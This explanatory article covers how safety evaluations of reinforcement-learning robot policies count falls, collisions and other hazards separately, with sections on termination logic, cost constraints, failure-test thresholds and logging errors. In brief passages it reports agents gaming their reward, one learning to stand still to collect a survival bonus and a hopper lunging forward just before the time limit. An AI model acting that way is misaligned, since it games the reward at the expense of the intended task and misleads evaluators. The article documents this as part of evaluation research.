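# Counting failures by hazard type in safety evaluations of reinforcement learning policies

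## Policies, hazards and failures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward based on the result, and training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over time. The result of training is a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent (the robot or program that acts) currently observes. A safety evaluation runs the policy many times and counts how often something unacceptable happens. Evaluators can report a single total or a separate count for each source of danger, such as falls and collisions. There is no established name for counting them separately.

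Take a walking robot that has to cross a room to a marked goal. A wall runs along part of the route and there is a pit in the floor. At each step, many times a second, the policy receives the sensor readings and sends back motor commands, and a reward arrives: perhaps a little for each centimetre of progress and a lot for reaching the goal. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise, the return, as

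$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One run, from a starting position until it ends or time runs out, is an episode. In a simple safety evaluation the engineers stop the training, start the robot 100 times and write down what happened in each episode: it reached the goal, fell, hit the wall, went into the pit, or did none of these before the time was up.

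### Hazard, failure and harm

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The wall and the pit are hazards, and so is loss of balance, even though it has no fixed location. A failure is an event that the evaluators have defined as unacceptable and assigned to a hazard. The number of falls they count, for example, depends on the measurable condition they choose to separate a stumble from a fall.

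A failure need not do harm. A robot that topples onto a padded laboratory floor has failed, and the evaluation should count it because the same fall in a hospital corridor could injure someone. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) write that the average current humanoid robot is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. They warn that such a machine can tip over and hurt a bystander it was not touching, or trap a toddler underneath.

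In the ISO/IEC guide, risk combines the severity of harm with its probability. That probability depends on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. Falls per 100 episodes estimates how often one hazardous event occurs under test conditions, but not who would be exposed to it.

The guide also calls for risk assessment hazard by hazard, and it warns designers against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. For example, cutting power to a legged robot that is about to hit somebody may prevent the collision but make the robot fall. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft still at committee stage in mid-2026, covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

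Some reinforcement learning benchmarks use "hazard" more narrowly than engineers do. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot moves around a cluttered floor. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that documents the suite, uses "hazards" for circular floor zones that the agent is penalized for entering. It lists fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins separately, although a pillar is also a hazard in the engineering sense. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, keeps the label.

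In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as death, "hazard" means a rate. *A transformer model for cause-specific hazard prediction* defines the cause-specific hazard as the instantaneous rate of one kind of event among patients who have had no event so far, and notes that it becomes a probability when time moves in discrete steps. For the robot, that probability is the chance of falling at a given step if the episode is still running. "Per-step failure rate" is plainer and leaves "hazard" free to mean the source of harm.

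### How an episode ends

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning tasks and distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, which may be a success, such as reaching the goal, or a failure, such as a fall. Truncation is a cutoff imposed from outside, usually after a fixed number of steps. OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, did not separate the two clearly, so a log from older code may not show whether an episode ended in a fall or at the time limit.

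mjlab's *Terminations*, a page of documentation for a robot-training library, shows what the distinction looks like in code. The programmer registers named yes-or-no tests, which the software runs at every step. In the example a test called "fallen" comes out true when the robot tilts more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees) from upright, and the library reports a terminal failure. Another test, "time_out", comes out true at the step limit, and the programmer marks it as a truncation.

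The difference matters in training because many algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the return to expect from there on. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. Pardo and colleagues recommend the following target for tasks with no natural time limit:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ended the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including timeouts} \end{cases}$$

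Here $r$ is the reward just received and $\hat{v}(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. After a fall the robot can earn no more reward, so $\hat{v}(s')$ is set to zero. At a timeout the robot was still on its feet and could have kept earning reward, so the estimate is kept. Code that treats timeouts as falls lowers the estimated value of positions from which the robot was not about to fall.

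A safety count makes the same mistake if it treats a timeout as a safety failure. A robot that walks too slowly and runs out of time two metres from the goal has failed at its task without falling, hitting the wall or entering the pit. Pardo and colleagues came across an extreme case, a simulated agent that learned to stay where it was and collect the bonus for remaining alive. Such an agent would rarely fall. The experimenter also chooses the time limit (1,000 steps is the default in two common simulators, according to *Learning to Locomote* (2020)), and a shorter one would produce more timeouts from the same policy. An evaluator who considers getting stuck unacceptable, for example in a rescue robot, needs a separate failure test for it.

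A robot that reaches the time limit may still have been unsafe. When Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to maximise its return over 300 steps, it generally learned to throw itself forward at the very end, which would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. They call this a "photo finish". An evaluation with the same time limit could log all such episodes as timeouts with no fall. Another Hopper agent, trained on episodes of only 200 steps but with the target above, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. A truncated episode shows that no failure occurred up to the step where it was cut off. Statisticians call this censoring, and any estimate of failure rates over time has to allow for it.

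### One reward, several costs

Reward alone can fail to deter an agent from dangerous actions. In another task from Pardo and colleagues, a car sits behind a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of advancing one slot. Overtaking raises that chance to 80% but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing otherwise, so the only penalty for a collision is losing the chance to earn that reward. With one slot to go and one step left, overtaking is the better choice because it gives an 80% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 50% for staying in the queue, and the risk of a crash does not affect that comparison.

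A designer could subtract a penalty for each collision. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want: if it is too small the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. They propose to standardise on the constrained Markov decision process, which they take from earlier work by Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds costs $c_1, \dots, c_k$, which are numbers kept apart from the reward, and a limit $d_i$ for each. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, and $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $i$ over an episode, the problem is

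$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

People choose the limits, and some methods change them during training. Ray and colleagues prefer limits to a weighted mixture of goals because a safety requirement usually has a threshold, and going beyond it does not make the system meaningfully safer.

For the walking robot, $k$ is 3. Let the first cost be 1 at the step when the robot falls and 0 at every other step, and define the other two the same way for touching the wall and entering the pit. The limits might be 0.05, 0.20 and 0.01. If a fall ends the episode, the robot can incur that cost only once, so $J_1$ is the probability of a fall and the limit of 0.05 allows five falls per 100 episodes on average. If the robot can touch the wall and keep walking, it can incur the wall cost many times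 in one episode. An episode with 20 steps of contact then adds as much as 20 episodes with one step of contact each. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also allows a cost that varies continuously with the distance to the constraint boundary.

These limits apply to averages, so a policy can satisfy all of them and still have an occasional episode with a very high total cost. Ray and colleagues mention variants that limit the probability of a large total cost, or the expected cost over the worst fraction of episodes.

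The framework allows a separate limit for each hazard, but researchers often use only one limit. At every step, Safety Gym provides a separate cost for each constrained kind of unsafe object, plus an aggregate cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set a single limit on the total of the aggregate cost, which is 1 for an unsafe interaction of any kind. *SafeDreamer* (2023) merged its safety requirements in the same way, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates its problem with one cost and one threshold from the start.

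### Why a total is not enough

Suppose that engineers test two policies for the walking robot in 100 episodes each, and that any failure ends the episode.

| | Falls | Collisions | Episodes with a failure | Falls as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 18 | 2 | 20% | 90% |
| Policy B | 2 | 18 | 20% | 10% |

A single yes-or-no failure signal gives both policies the same score, although they need different repairs. Policy A cannot keep its balance, so its engineers might add pushes and uneven ground to the training. Policy B stays upright but walks into walls, so its engineers would look at its sensors or at how early it begins to turn. A single limit of 0.20 on total failures would pass both policies. With separate limits of 0.05 on falls and 0.20 on collisions, only B would pass, because on these counts A far exceeds the limit on falls.

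The total failure rate can also hide a change for the worse. If retraining turned policy A into policy B, the robot would have 16 fewer falls and 16 more collisions, but the total would still be 20%. The failure shares in the last column of the table don't show how often each type of failure occurs. A policy with 9 falls and 1 collision in 100 episodes has the same failure shares as policy A but falls half as often. Readers therefore need the count for each hazard and the number of episodes.

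Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, found that papers on robot learning mostly give a success rate, often with little or no information about the number of runs. They recommend also publishing the categories of failure and the frequency of each, with written descriptions and pictures or video. People who want to build a policy into a larger system would then know what to expect from it. Later work would also have a baseline for measuring changes in the type or frequency of failures, a form of progress that may not show up in a success rate. The argument for separate counts also applies to hazards in reinforcement learning, although the paper's own evidence comes from robot arms whose policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, and mostly concerns failures at the task rather than dangers.

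In the main example given by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot arm has to push a bowl of fake fruit to a particular area of a table. Six policies learned the task from the same demonstrations. Policy 5 missed the bowl nine times when reaching for it, while policies 1, 2 and 3 never did. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that a difference like this can point researchers to a design decision worth examining.

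They also report a real pair much like policies A and B. Each policy tried 20 times to put an energy bar on a tray, starting from the same ten layouts, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running. One succeeded 13 times and the other 14, too close to say which was better. In six of its seven failures, the policy with 13 successes failed to grasp the bar or dropped it early. The other picked up the bar in all 20 runs, but in six of them it then moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else.

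Collisions with other objects did not count as failures in that test, so the result has no direct bearing on safety. In a pancake-flipping task, the evaluator recorded collisions separately. The policy with the lowest success rate, 4 of 23 runs, never hit anything, while a policy that succeeded in 11 of 17 runs hit something in 2 of them. Two collisions are weak evidence about either policy's true collision rate, but a table of success rates would have left them out.

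## Defining a failure for each hazard

To count falls, collisions and pit entries separately, engineers need a failure test for each, which is a rule that a computer can apply at every step of an episode. Writing one takes four decisions. For the wall in the walking robot's room, they first choose a quantity that the simulator or the sensors can measure, such as contact force. Then they set a threshold, perhaps 5 N, and choose which parts of the body the test covers. A test on the torso alone misses a hand that strikes the wall, while a test on every part also counts a hand that the robot puts out to steady itself. Finally, they decide whether a violation ends the episode or adds a cost while the robot walks on.

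If $q_h(s)$ is the quantity measured in state $s$ for hazard $h$, and $\theta_h$ is the threshold, the test is

$$f_h(s) = \mathbf{1}[\,q_h(s) > \theta_h\,]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not. For a quantity such as torso height, where low values are the dangerous ones, the inequality points the other way. A fall usually ends the episode because the robot cannot carry on. Ending it at a light touch on the wall would throw away whatever the robot went on to do, including any later fall.

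### When a robot has fallen

Two studies of humanoid robots define a fall differently. In *Echo in the Steps*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Unitree's G1 to cross boxes, stakes and narrow beams raised above the ground. In *LiDAR-based Humanoid Navigation in Dynamic, Non-Convex Environments via Spatio-Temporal Safe Corridors*, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2026) simulated Agility Robotics' Digit walking among moving obstacles. Each study sets several conditions and counts a fall when any one of them is met.

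| | Lee and colleagues (G1) | Kumbhar and Artemiadis (Digit) |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | More than 1.0 rad (57°) from upright | More than 0.785 rad (45°) in roll or in pitch |
| Height | Root less than 0.9 m above a reference level | Torso below 0.5 m |
| Contact | More than 1 N on the torso | No condition |

Roll is a lean to the side, and pitch is a lean forwards or backwards. The root is the part of the robot's body from which the simulator calculates the positions of the other parts.

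The Digit test counts a robot as fallen if it pitches forward by 50 degrees, even if it catches itself. The G1 test does not count that motion if the torso touches nothing and the root stays high enough. The G1 test does count an upright robot that brushes a box with its chest, because its contact threshold is only 1 N, about the weight of a 100-gram object. The Digit test does not count this contact. Digit's tilt limit is tighter, but the G1 test can still count a lean that the Digit test allows. A robot that leans 44 degrees to the side and 44 degrees forward at once is within Digit's limit on each angle, but its total tilt is about 59 degrees, which exceeds the G1 limit.

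The two heights are hard to compare because the robots differ and because Lee and colleagues measure from a fixed reference level (zero, or the height of the environment's origin if that is lower) rather than from the surface under the robot's feet. A fixed level suits raised terrain, since a robot that slips off a beam and lands on its feet still counts as a failure under the height condition if its root is below 0.9 m when it stands on the ground.

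*Echo in the Steps* also gives two versions of its failure test. In the main text, an episode ends when any part of the robot's body touches the ground or when the robot stays on the starting platform for more than 3 seconds. In the appendix, it ends when the torso touches the ground or when the robot stays on the platform for more than 4 seconds. A foot that misses a beam and touches the ground is therefore a failure under the main text's rule but not, by itself, under the appendix's. Both versions end the episode if the robot never sets off, and the appendix lists this as a failure. An evaluator who counted every failure termination as a fall would include robots that had only stood still.

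The Digit system is a planner, not a learned policy. It predicts where the obstacles will move, computes footsteps that avoid them, and passes those footsteps to a controller that moves the joints. In 50 simulated trials in an arena 24 m square, it reached the goal without falling or colliding 96% of the time. It did worse in an arena 8 m square with the same number of obstacles. Kumbhar and Artemiadis report that most failures were falls rather than collisions. They infer that the robot was still avoiding obstacles but was nearing its physical limits.

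This finding is useful, but the paper does not report how many failures of each type occurred, and the balance between types depends partly on the tests used to detect them. The evaluation detects a collision from the distance between the robot's centre of mass and the obstacle's walls. Depending on the distance required, an outstretched arm could clip a wall without being counted. A 45-degree tilt limit also counts some recoverable stumbles as falls.

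### Five kinds of constraint in CRAX

A benchmark has to define failures for many robots at once. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents eight simulated tasks with five types of constraint. Most violations add a cost and let the episode continue. The "hazard" type covers only obstacles and zones.

| Constraint | What counts as a violation | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard (solid) | Touching an obstacle | $c_{\text{col}}$ for each obstacle touched |
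| Hazard (zone) | Entering a circular zone of radius $r$ | $c_{\text{prox}} \max(0,\, 1 - d/r)$ |
| Velocity | Speed $v$ above a limit $\tau$ | $w\,\mathbf{1}[v > \tau]$ |
| Height | Height $h$ above a limit $h_{\max}$ | $w \max(0,\, h - h_{\max})/\delta$ |
| Contact | A restricted foot touching the floor | $\beta$ for each such foot |
| Boundary | Leaving the permitted area | $c_b$ |

In the table, $d$ is the distance to the centre of the zone, $\delta$ is a scaling constant, and $c_{\text{col}}$, $c_{\text{prox}}$, $w$, $\beta$ and $c_b$ are weights that the designers set. The height constraint imitates a low ceiling, so the humanoid has to crouch as it moves forward. It is unrelated to falling. The contact constraint makes a six-legged robot walk with particular feet off the floor.

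Some of these costs are binary, and others grow with the size of the violation. The binary velocity cost is the same for a robot slightly over the limit and for one at twice the limit. CRAX also offers a graded version, $w \max(0, v - \tau)$. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its total cost per episode stays below 25. With a weight of 1, the binary cost reaches 25 after 25 steps of speeding by any amount, but the graded cost takes 250 steps to reach it if the robot is 0.1 m/s too fast. An evaluator who sees only a total cost of 25 can't tell which of these happened.

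In the Pathway task, where a two-legged walker has to avoid zones on the ground, the cost of a misplaced foot grows with the square of how far it is into the zone, $(1 - d/r)^2$. A foot halfway between the edge and the centre incurs 25 times the cost of one that is a tenth of the way in. The task also adds a penalty to the same cost if the walker falls, so the total combines two hazards, and anyone who wants to count falls has to record them separately.

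Tomilin and colleagues based the velocity thresholds on the speed that an unconstrained agent of the same type reaches, not on harm. The easiest level uses that speed as the limit, which is 1.41 m/s for the humanoid, and the harder levels use 75% and 50% of it. This is a sensible way to make a benchmark progressively harder, but a humanoid that stays within 1.41 m/s has not met any standard for walking near people.

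CRAX mostly handles falls by ending the episode when the torso leaves a "healthy" range. For the humanoid, the range is 1.0 to 2.0 m in height, with no condition on tilt. Hopper, a one-legged robot, must stay above 0.7 m and within 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) of upright. HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, has no such range and its episodes never end early, so counting terminations would record no falls however often it landed on its back. Ranges with an upper limit also end the episode when a robot leaps too high. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the range for the simplest agent, a sphere, is meant to detect when it is launched off the ground, not when it falls.

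### What counts as a collision

A collision test can be based on the robot, the object it might hit, or the force between them. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) compared two of these on the same episodes in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. A simulated robot arm had to complete tabletop tasks without disturbing a designated object nearby, which was moving in most conditions. The policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motion commands. It was trained on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran it alone and with a shield, a program that adjusts commands when they would bring the arm too close to the object.

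The main test records a collision if the object's displacements along the three axes add up to more than 1 mm at any step. The arm can trigger this test without touching the object, for example by pushing something else into it, so Agarwal and Raghunathan also recorded physical contact between the arm and the object.

| Test | Episodes flagged without shield | Episodes flagged with shield | Relative reduction |
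|---|---|---|---|
| Object displaced by more than 1 mm | 65.62% | 27.27% | 58% |
| Arm touched the object | 53.85% | 13.17% | 76% |

The shield performs better on both tests, and all four systems that Agarwal and Raghunathan compared rank in the same order on each. The size of the improvement differs between the tests because the shield was better at preventing contact than at preventing slight disturbances. The arm had touched the object in 82% of the flagged episodes without the shield, but in only 48% of those with it. A reader who assumed that "collision" meant the arm hitting the object would therefore underestimate the shield's effect.

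Agarwal and Raghunathan did not end an episode after a collision, so they could see what the policy did next. Without the shield, the policy completed the task in 62.93% of episodes. This total includes 29.35% with no collision and 33.58% in which the policy disturbed the object along the way. If every collision had ended the episode, that second group would have looked the same as runs in which the policy achieved nothing.

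*ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) uses collision force to define a failure. Its simulated robot, a Fetch with a wheeled base and one arm, picks up and puts down objects in an apartment and opens and closes a fridge and a drawer. An attempt fails when the collision forces on the robot, added up over the episode, exceed 5,000 N for picking, 7,500 N for placing, or 10,000 N for opening and closing. In one task, a policy trained on all the objects failed because of excessive collisions in about a third of its attempts to pick up a box of crackers. A policy trained only on that box failed for the same reason in 17% of its attempts.

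Shukla and colleagues then scored picking and placing with a force limit of 1,400 N, which they take from industry safety standards. They tested policies trained by reinforcement learning and others trained by imitation. Success dropped by 5 to 20%, depending on the subtask. The policies had not changed, so the whole drop came from the stricter definition of an unsafe run.

Even the lower limit is hard to relate to injury because it applies to accumulated force. The simulator usually runs at 20 control steps a second. If the software adds one reading per step, a robot that leans on a counter with 70 N for one second accumulates 1,400 N, the same total as a single 1,400 N blow lasting one step. At 40 steps a second, the same lean would total 2,800 N. A test meant to protect people would also need at least a limit on peak force.

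### Hazards that need two conditions

Some hazards exist only when two conditions hold together. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated an arm that carries objects past a battery module with two exposed terminals. A conductive object can short-circuit the battery when it is close to both terminals at once. Being close to only one does not create that danger. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the gaps between the object and the two terminals, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowance, the test is

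$$\max(d_1, d_2) \le \varepsilon.$$

A conventional keep-out zone around each terminal would use $\min(d_1, d_2) \le \varepsilon$, which is true when the object is near either terminal. When Cao and colleagues ran OpenVLA, another policy learned from demonstrations, the object was within 20 mm of both terminals on 0.2% of steps and within 20 mm of at least one on 10.9%. At 40 mm, the figures were 3.7% and 41.9%. Most of the steps that the "either" condition would count as possible short circuits are therefore harmless.

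The two conditions also have to hold at the same moment, so the evaluator takes the larger of the two gaps at each step and records the smallest value over the episode. Logging only the closest approach to each terminal is not enough, because an object might pass close to one terminal and reach the other several seconds later.

The allowance can change what the test measures. In one layout the terminals were 72 mm apart, so the midpoint was 36 mm from each. With an allowance of 20 mm, an object centred between them must extend at least 16 mm towards each terminal to count. With 40 mm, an object of any size at the midpoint counts, even one too small to bridge the gap.

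The choice of allowance affected a comparison between two safety filters, programs that check each action and replace the ones they reject. One filter intervened when the object came near both terminals, and the other when it came near either. Cao and colleagues normally scored episodes with an allowance of 20 mm. When they re-scored the same episodes at 50 mm, the apparent ranking of the filters reversed, with hazard events in 54.7% of episodes for the "both" filter and 43.8% for the "either" filter.

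### Checking a test

A false alarm is a flagged event that was not a failure, and a miss is a failure that the test did not flag. Reviewers can find both directly by watching a sample of episodes. Suppose a fall test flags 100 of 1,000 episodes. Reviewers watch all 100 and see that the robot recovered in 15 of them. They also watch 100 of the other 900 and find two falls, which suggests about 18 misses, although an estimate based on two cases is rough. The true number of falls would then be about 103. The test's count of 100 is close to this only because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, which might not happen with a policy that stumbles and recovers far more often.

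False alarms often come from a badly chosen reference point. In one of Agarwal and Raghunathan's conditions, the object travels 300 mm by design, so they measure its displacement from its programmed position at that moment and count only unplanned movement. If they measured from its starting position, every episode in which it moved would count as a collision. Cao and colleagues' test may raise false alarms for a different reason, because it uses only geometry. They had no electrical model to determine whether an object 20 mm from both terminals would cause a short circuit.

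If the battery workcell relied on detecting contact, it could miss a whole class of failures. In one set of layouts, two thirds of the hazard events occurred without the object touching anything. Cao and colleagues tried a contact-based filter, which reduced the number of completed tasks but did not change the hazard rate.

Measurement errors can also make a failure test miss events. When Cao and colleagues gave a filter a carried-object size that was typically wrong by 10 mm, hazard events rose from 1.6% to 12.0% of episodes. Errors of 20 mm in the terminals' positions raised them only to 9.4%. If the software underestimates the object's size, it overestimates the object's distance from both terminals. A failure test that used the same faulty measurements would miss events for the same reason. Cao and colleagues avoided this by scoring with the simulator's true geometry, which an evaluator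 of a real robot does not have.

If evaluators log the measured quantity as well as the verdict, they can check sensitivity to the threshold by re-scoring old episodes with other thresholds. Agarwal and Raghunathan did this for the stationary objects by replacing the 1 mm threshold with 10 mm. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the collision rate by 6.12 percentage points at 1 mm and 5.12 points at 10 mm, so the benefit of the extra guarding does not depend on the exact threshold.

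The count of zero is much more sensitive to the allowance when the battery terminals are 38 mm apart. The closest the carried carton came to both terminals was 20.1 mm, which gives no hazard events with an allowance of 20 mm and at least one with 21 mm. The zero also depended a good deal on the battery's position, since the arm carried the carton over the top of it. A count of zero is informative only if the policy had a real opportunity to fail. With a different policy, the object stayed more than 250 mm away when the battery was beside its route, but came within 20 mm in 9.4% of episodes when the battery was on the route.

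Cost limits need the same check. On the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, finished within the cost limit of 25. So finishing within the limit on these tasks is not evidence that a safety method works. However, agents trained with SAC, which also ignores costs, exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height.

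Finally, evaluators should apply every test to the starting state, before the policy has acted. Shukla and colleagues start each episode with the robot not colliding with anything. Otherwise, the robot could accumulate force from a bad starting position and fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. In one published manipulation benchmark suite, for example, objects start inside the region that incurs cost. For a robot arm, a simple check is to run some episodes in which the arm stays still. Any failures then come from the starting layout, other moving objects or the test itself.

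## Recording failures and assigning them to hazards

A failure test gives a yes-or-no answer at every step. To turn these answers into a results table with one number per hazard, engineers have to store which test came out true, then decide how to count the results and which hazard each one belongs to. A mistake or a different choice in this process can change the table even when the robot's behavior is the same.

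### From the test to the log

Robot-training libraries often leave the tests to a component called a termination manager. The one in ORBIT, the predecessor of Isaac Lab (a framework for training robots in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator), runs every test on many simulated copies of the robot at once. Each test returns a list of true-or-false values, one for each copy, and the manager merges the lists. For the walking robot, if every failure ends the episode,

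$$\text{terminated} = f_{\text{fall}} \lor f_{\text{wall}} \lor f_{\text{pit}}, \qquad \text{done} = \text{terminated} \lor \text{time-out}$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The training algorithm needs only these merged values. Neither value identifies the hazard, so ORBIT also stores each test's result under the test's name. It overwrites those results the next time it runs the tests, and by then the robot may be back at a starting position. The evaluator's software therefore has to copy the names of the tests that came out true, along with the measured tilt, height or force, before that happens.

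ORBIT's "terminated" value also covers robots that succeed at the task, so an evaluator has to exclude them from any count of failures.

mjlab has a built-in test for a different problem. It ends the episode when the simulated physics produces infinite values or values that are not numbers, which means that the simulation has broken down. Unless the programmer marks this test as a truncation, mjlab reports a terminal failure, just as it does for a fall. These episodes need a row of their own in the results. Counting them as falls would blame the policy for a numerical fault, but dropping them could hide dangerous behaviour if the simulation tends to break down during violent impacts.

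Two tests can also be true on the same step. A toppling robot may exceed its tilt limit and drop below its height limit together, and ORBIT then adds one to the count for each test. If 50 episodes end in falls, with the tilt test true in all 50 and the height test true in 30 of them, the log would show 80 terminations from 50 episodes. An evaluator can avoid this double counting by listing the tests that belong to each hazard and counting one fall if any of them is true. A robot that touches the wall on the same step as it tips over is harder to classify, since those tests belong to different hazards. If the log keeps both names, the evaluator can decide later how to classify the episode and explain the choice.

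### A logging error in Isaac Lab

Whenever ORBIT reset some copies of the robot, it counted how many of them met each termination condition at that moment. Isaac Lab logged terminations the same way until August 2025. According to Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog*, this made the totals inaccurate and obscured what was happening during training.

Failure counts can mislead when the program drawing the charts receives a new count only at a reset and repeats the last one at every step in between. Suppose ten copies of a robot start together, three fall at step 100, and the other seven reach the time limit at step 900. The program records three falls at each of the 800 steps from 100 to 899, then seven time-outs at each of the 100 steps from 900 to 999. The averages over those 900 steps are 2.7 falls and 0.8 time-outs. Falls therefore look more than three times as common as time-outs, although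 only three of the ten episodes ended in a fall.

The corrected version logs how episodes ended instead of the count at one instant. Isaac Lab's *Release Notes* describe the new figure as the aggregated percentage of environments (the simulated copies) that each test ended. For the invented run, it would be 30% for falls and 70% for time-outs. The notes list the correction as a breaking change, meaning one that can disrupt code written for earlier versions. A script written to handle counts will now receive percentages, and a chart that spans the update will mix counts with percentages.

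Good logging doesn't correct a faulty test. Two weeks after that correction, the developers fixed a reversed test for excessive joint effort. The simulator computes the torque that a motor should produce, then applies a torque within the motor's limit. The two are equal unless the computed torque exceeds the limit. The old test reported a violation when they were equal instead of when they differed.

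In March 2025 the developers had fixed another fault, in which the setting that activates contact sensors was always off for some simulated objects, even when the user had turned it on. A collision test that relied on those sensors could have reported zero collisions for any policy. Engineers can catch both kinds of fault by causing a failure on purpose, such as driving the robot into a wall or commanding more torque than a joint can deliver, and checking that the expected entry appears in the log.

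### Separate costs and merged costs

A termination log covers only the tests that end an episode. If the robot may touch the wall and walk on, that contact has to go into the cost record. Safety Gym, the benchmark from Ray and colleagues, stores its separate costs in fields called `cost_{kind}` and the aggregate in a field called `cost`, which the designer can set up in either of two ways:

$$c_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k c_k \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_{\text{any}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{at least one } c_k \neq 0].$$

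Suppose a robot touches a pillar while standing in a forbidden floor zone. Each of the two separate costs is 1, so their sum is 2, but the yes-or-no aggregate is 1. The separate costs can't be recovered from the yes-or-no aggregate, so an evaluator who wants a count for each hazard has to save the separate fields while the policy is running. The drawback of the sum is that one movement can add more than 1 to it, because some objects in Safety Gym have several kinds of cost.

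Safety Gym also records a cost only for the kinds of object that the designer has chosen to penalise. The easier of its two constrained Goal tasks includes a vase, and the easier of its two constrained Push tasks includes a pillar. Neither object is penalised, so a robot can hit it repeatedly and still finish with a total cost of zero.

*Safety-Gymnasium* keeps costs separate in its formal definition and gives each one its own limit. In its multi-agent tasks, each agent also has its own set of cost functions. Without separate functions for each agent, a record of a collision between two robots would not show which robot to retrain.

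*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of its training method that has no cost limit and adds Safety Gym's costs to the reward with a fixed weight. The return from such a run is a poor safety record, because a low value could come from slow progress or frequent collisions. An evaluator could still distinguish the two by using the separate cost fields.

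### Four ways to count the same episode

Suppose each second of the walking robot's episode has 50 time steps. Its hand brushes the wall from step 201 to 207, comes away for two steps, and brushes it again from step 210 to 214, for a total of 12 steps of contact. At step 231 the robot falls and the episode ends.

An evaluator could count the steps in violation, the distinct events, the episodes affected, or only the first hazard. To see how each choice affects a results table, suppose that 10 of 100 episodes go exactly like this one. In another 20 the robot falls without touching the wall, and in the remaining 70 nothing goes wrong.

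| Tally | This episode: wall | This episode: fall | 100 episodes: wall | 100 episodes: falls | Wall's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in violation | 12 | 1 | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Distinct events | 2 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Episodes affected | 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| First cause only | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Whether the wall is the main problem or the smaller one depends on what the evaluator counts. Counting steps makes sense if the damage grows with the length of contact, as it might when a robot scrapes along a painted surface. The step count also depends on the control rate, as does a running total of collision force. Counting events requires a rule for when separate contacts belong to the same event. If the evaluator treated contacts less than a tenth of a second apart as one event, this episode would have one wall event. The number of episodes affected can be used to estimate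 the chance that a run includes at least one failure of that kind, which buyers often want to know.

"First cause" is ambiguous. The table uses it to mean the first violation of any kind, so it counts these ten episodes as wall contacts and omits their falls. If it meant the first test that ended the episode, all ten would count as falls and the wall contacts would be omitted, because touching the wall never ended an episode. Both definitions record at most one hazard per episode, so each can omit other failures.

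The counting method changed the ranking of failure types in a study of simulated household robots. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined policies that learn from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. In their main chart, they counted each failure type once per task, even if it occurred in several of the task's ten runs. When they counted every occurrence, doing sub-tasks in the wrong order overtook collisions and became nearly as common as failures in placing objects. Object-handling problems also overtook navigation problems.

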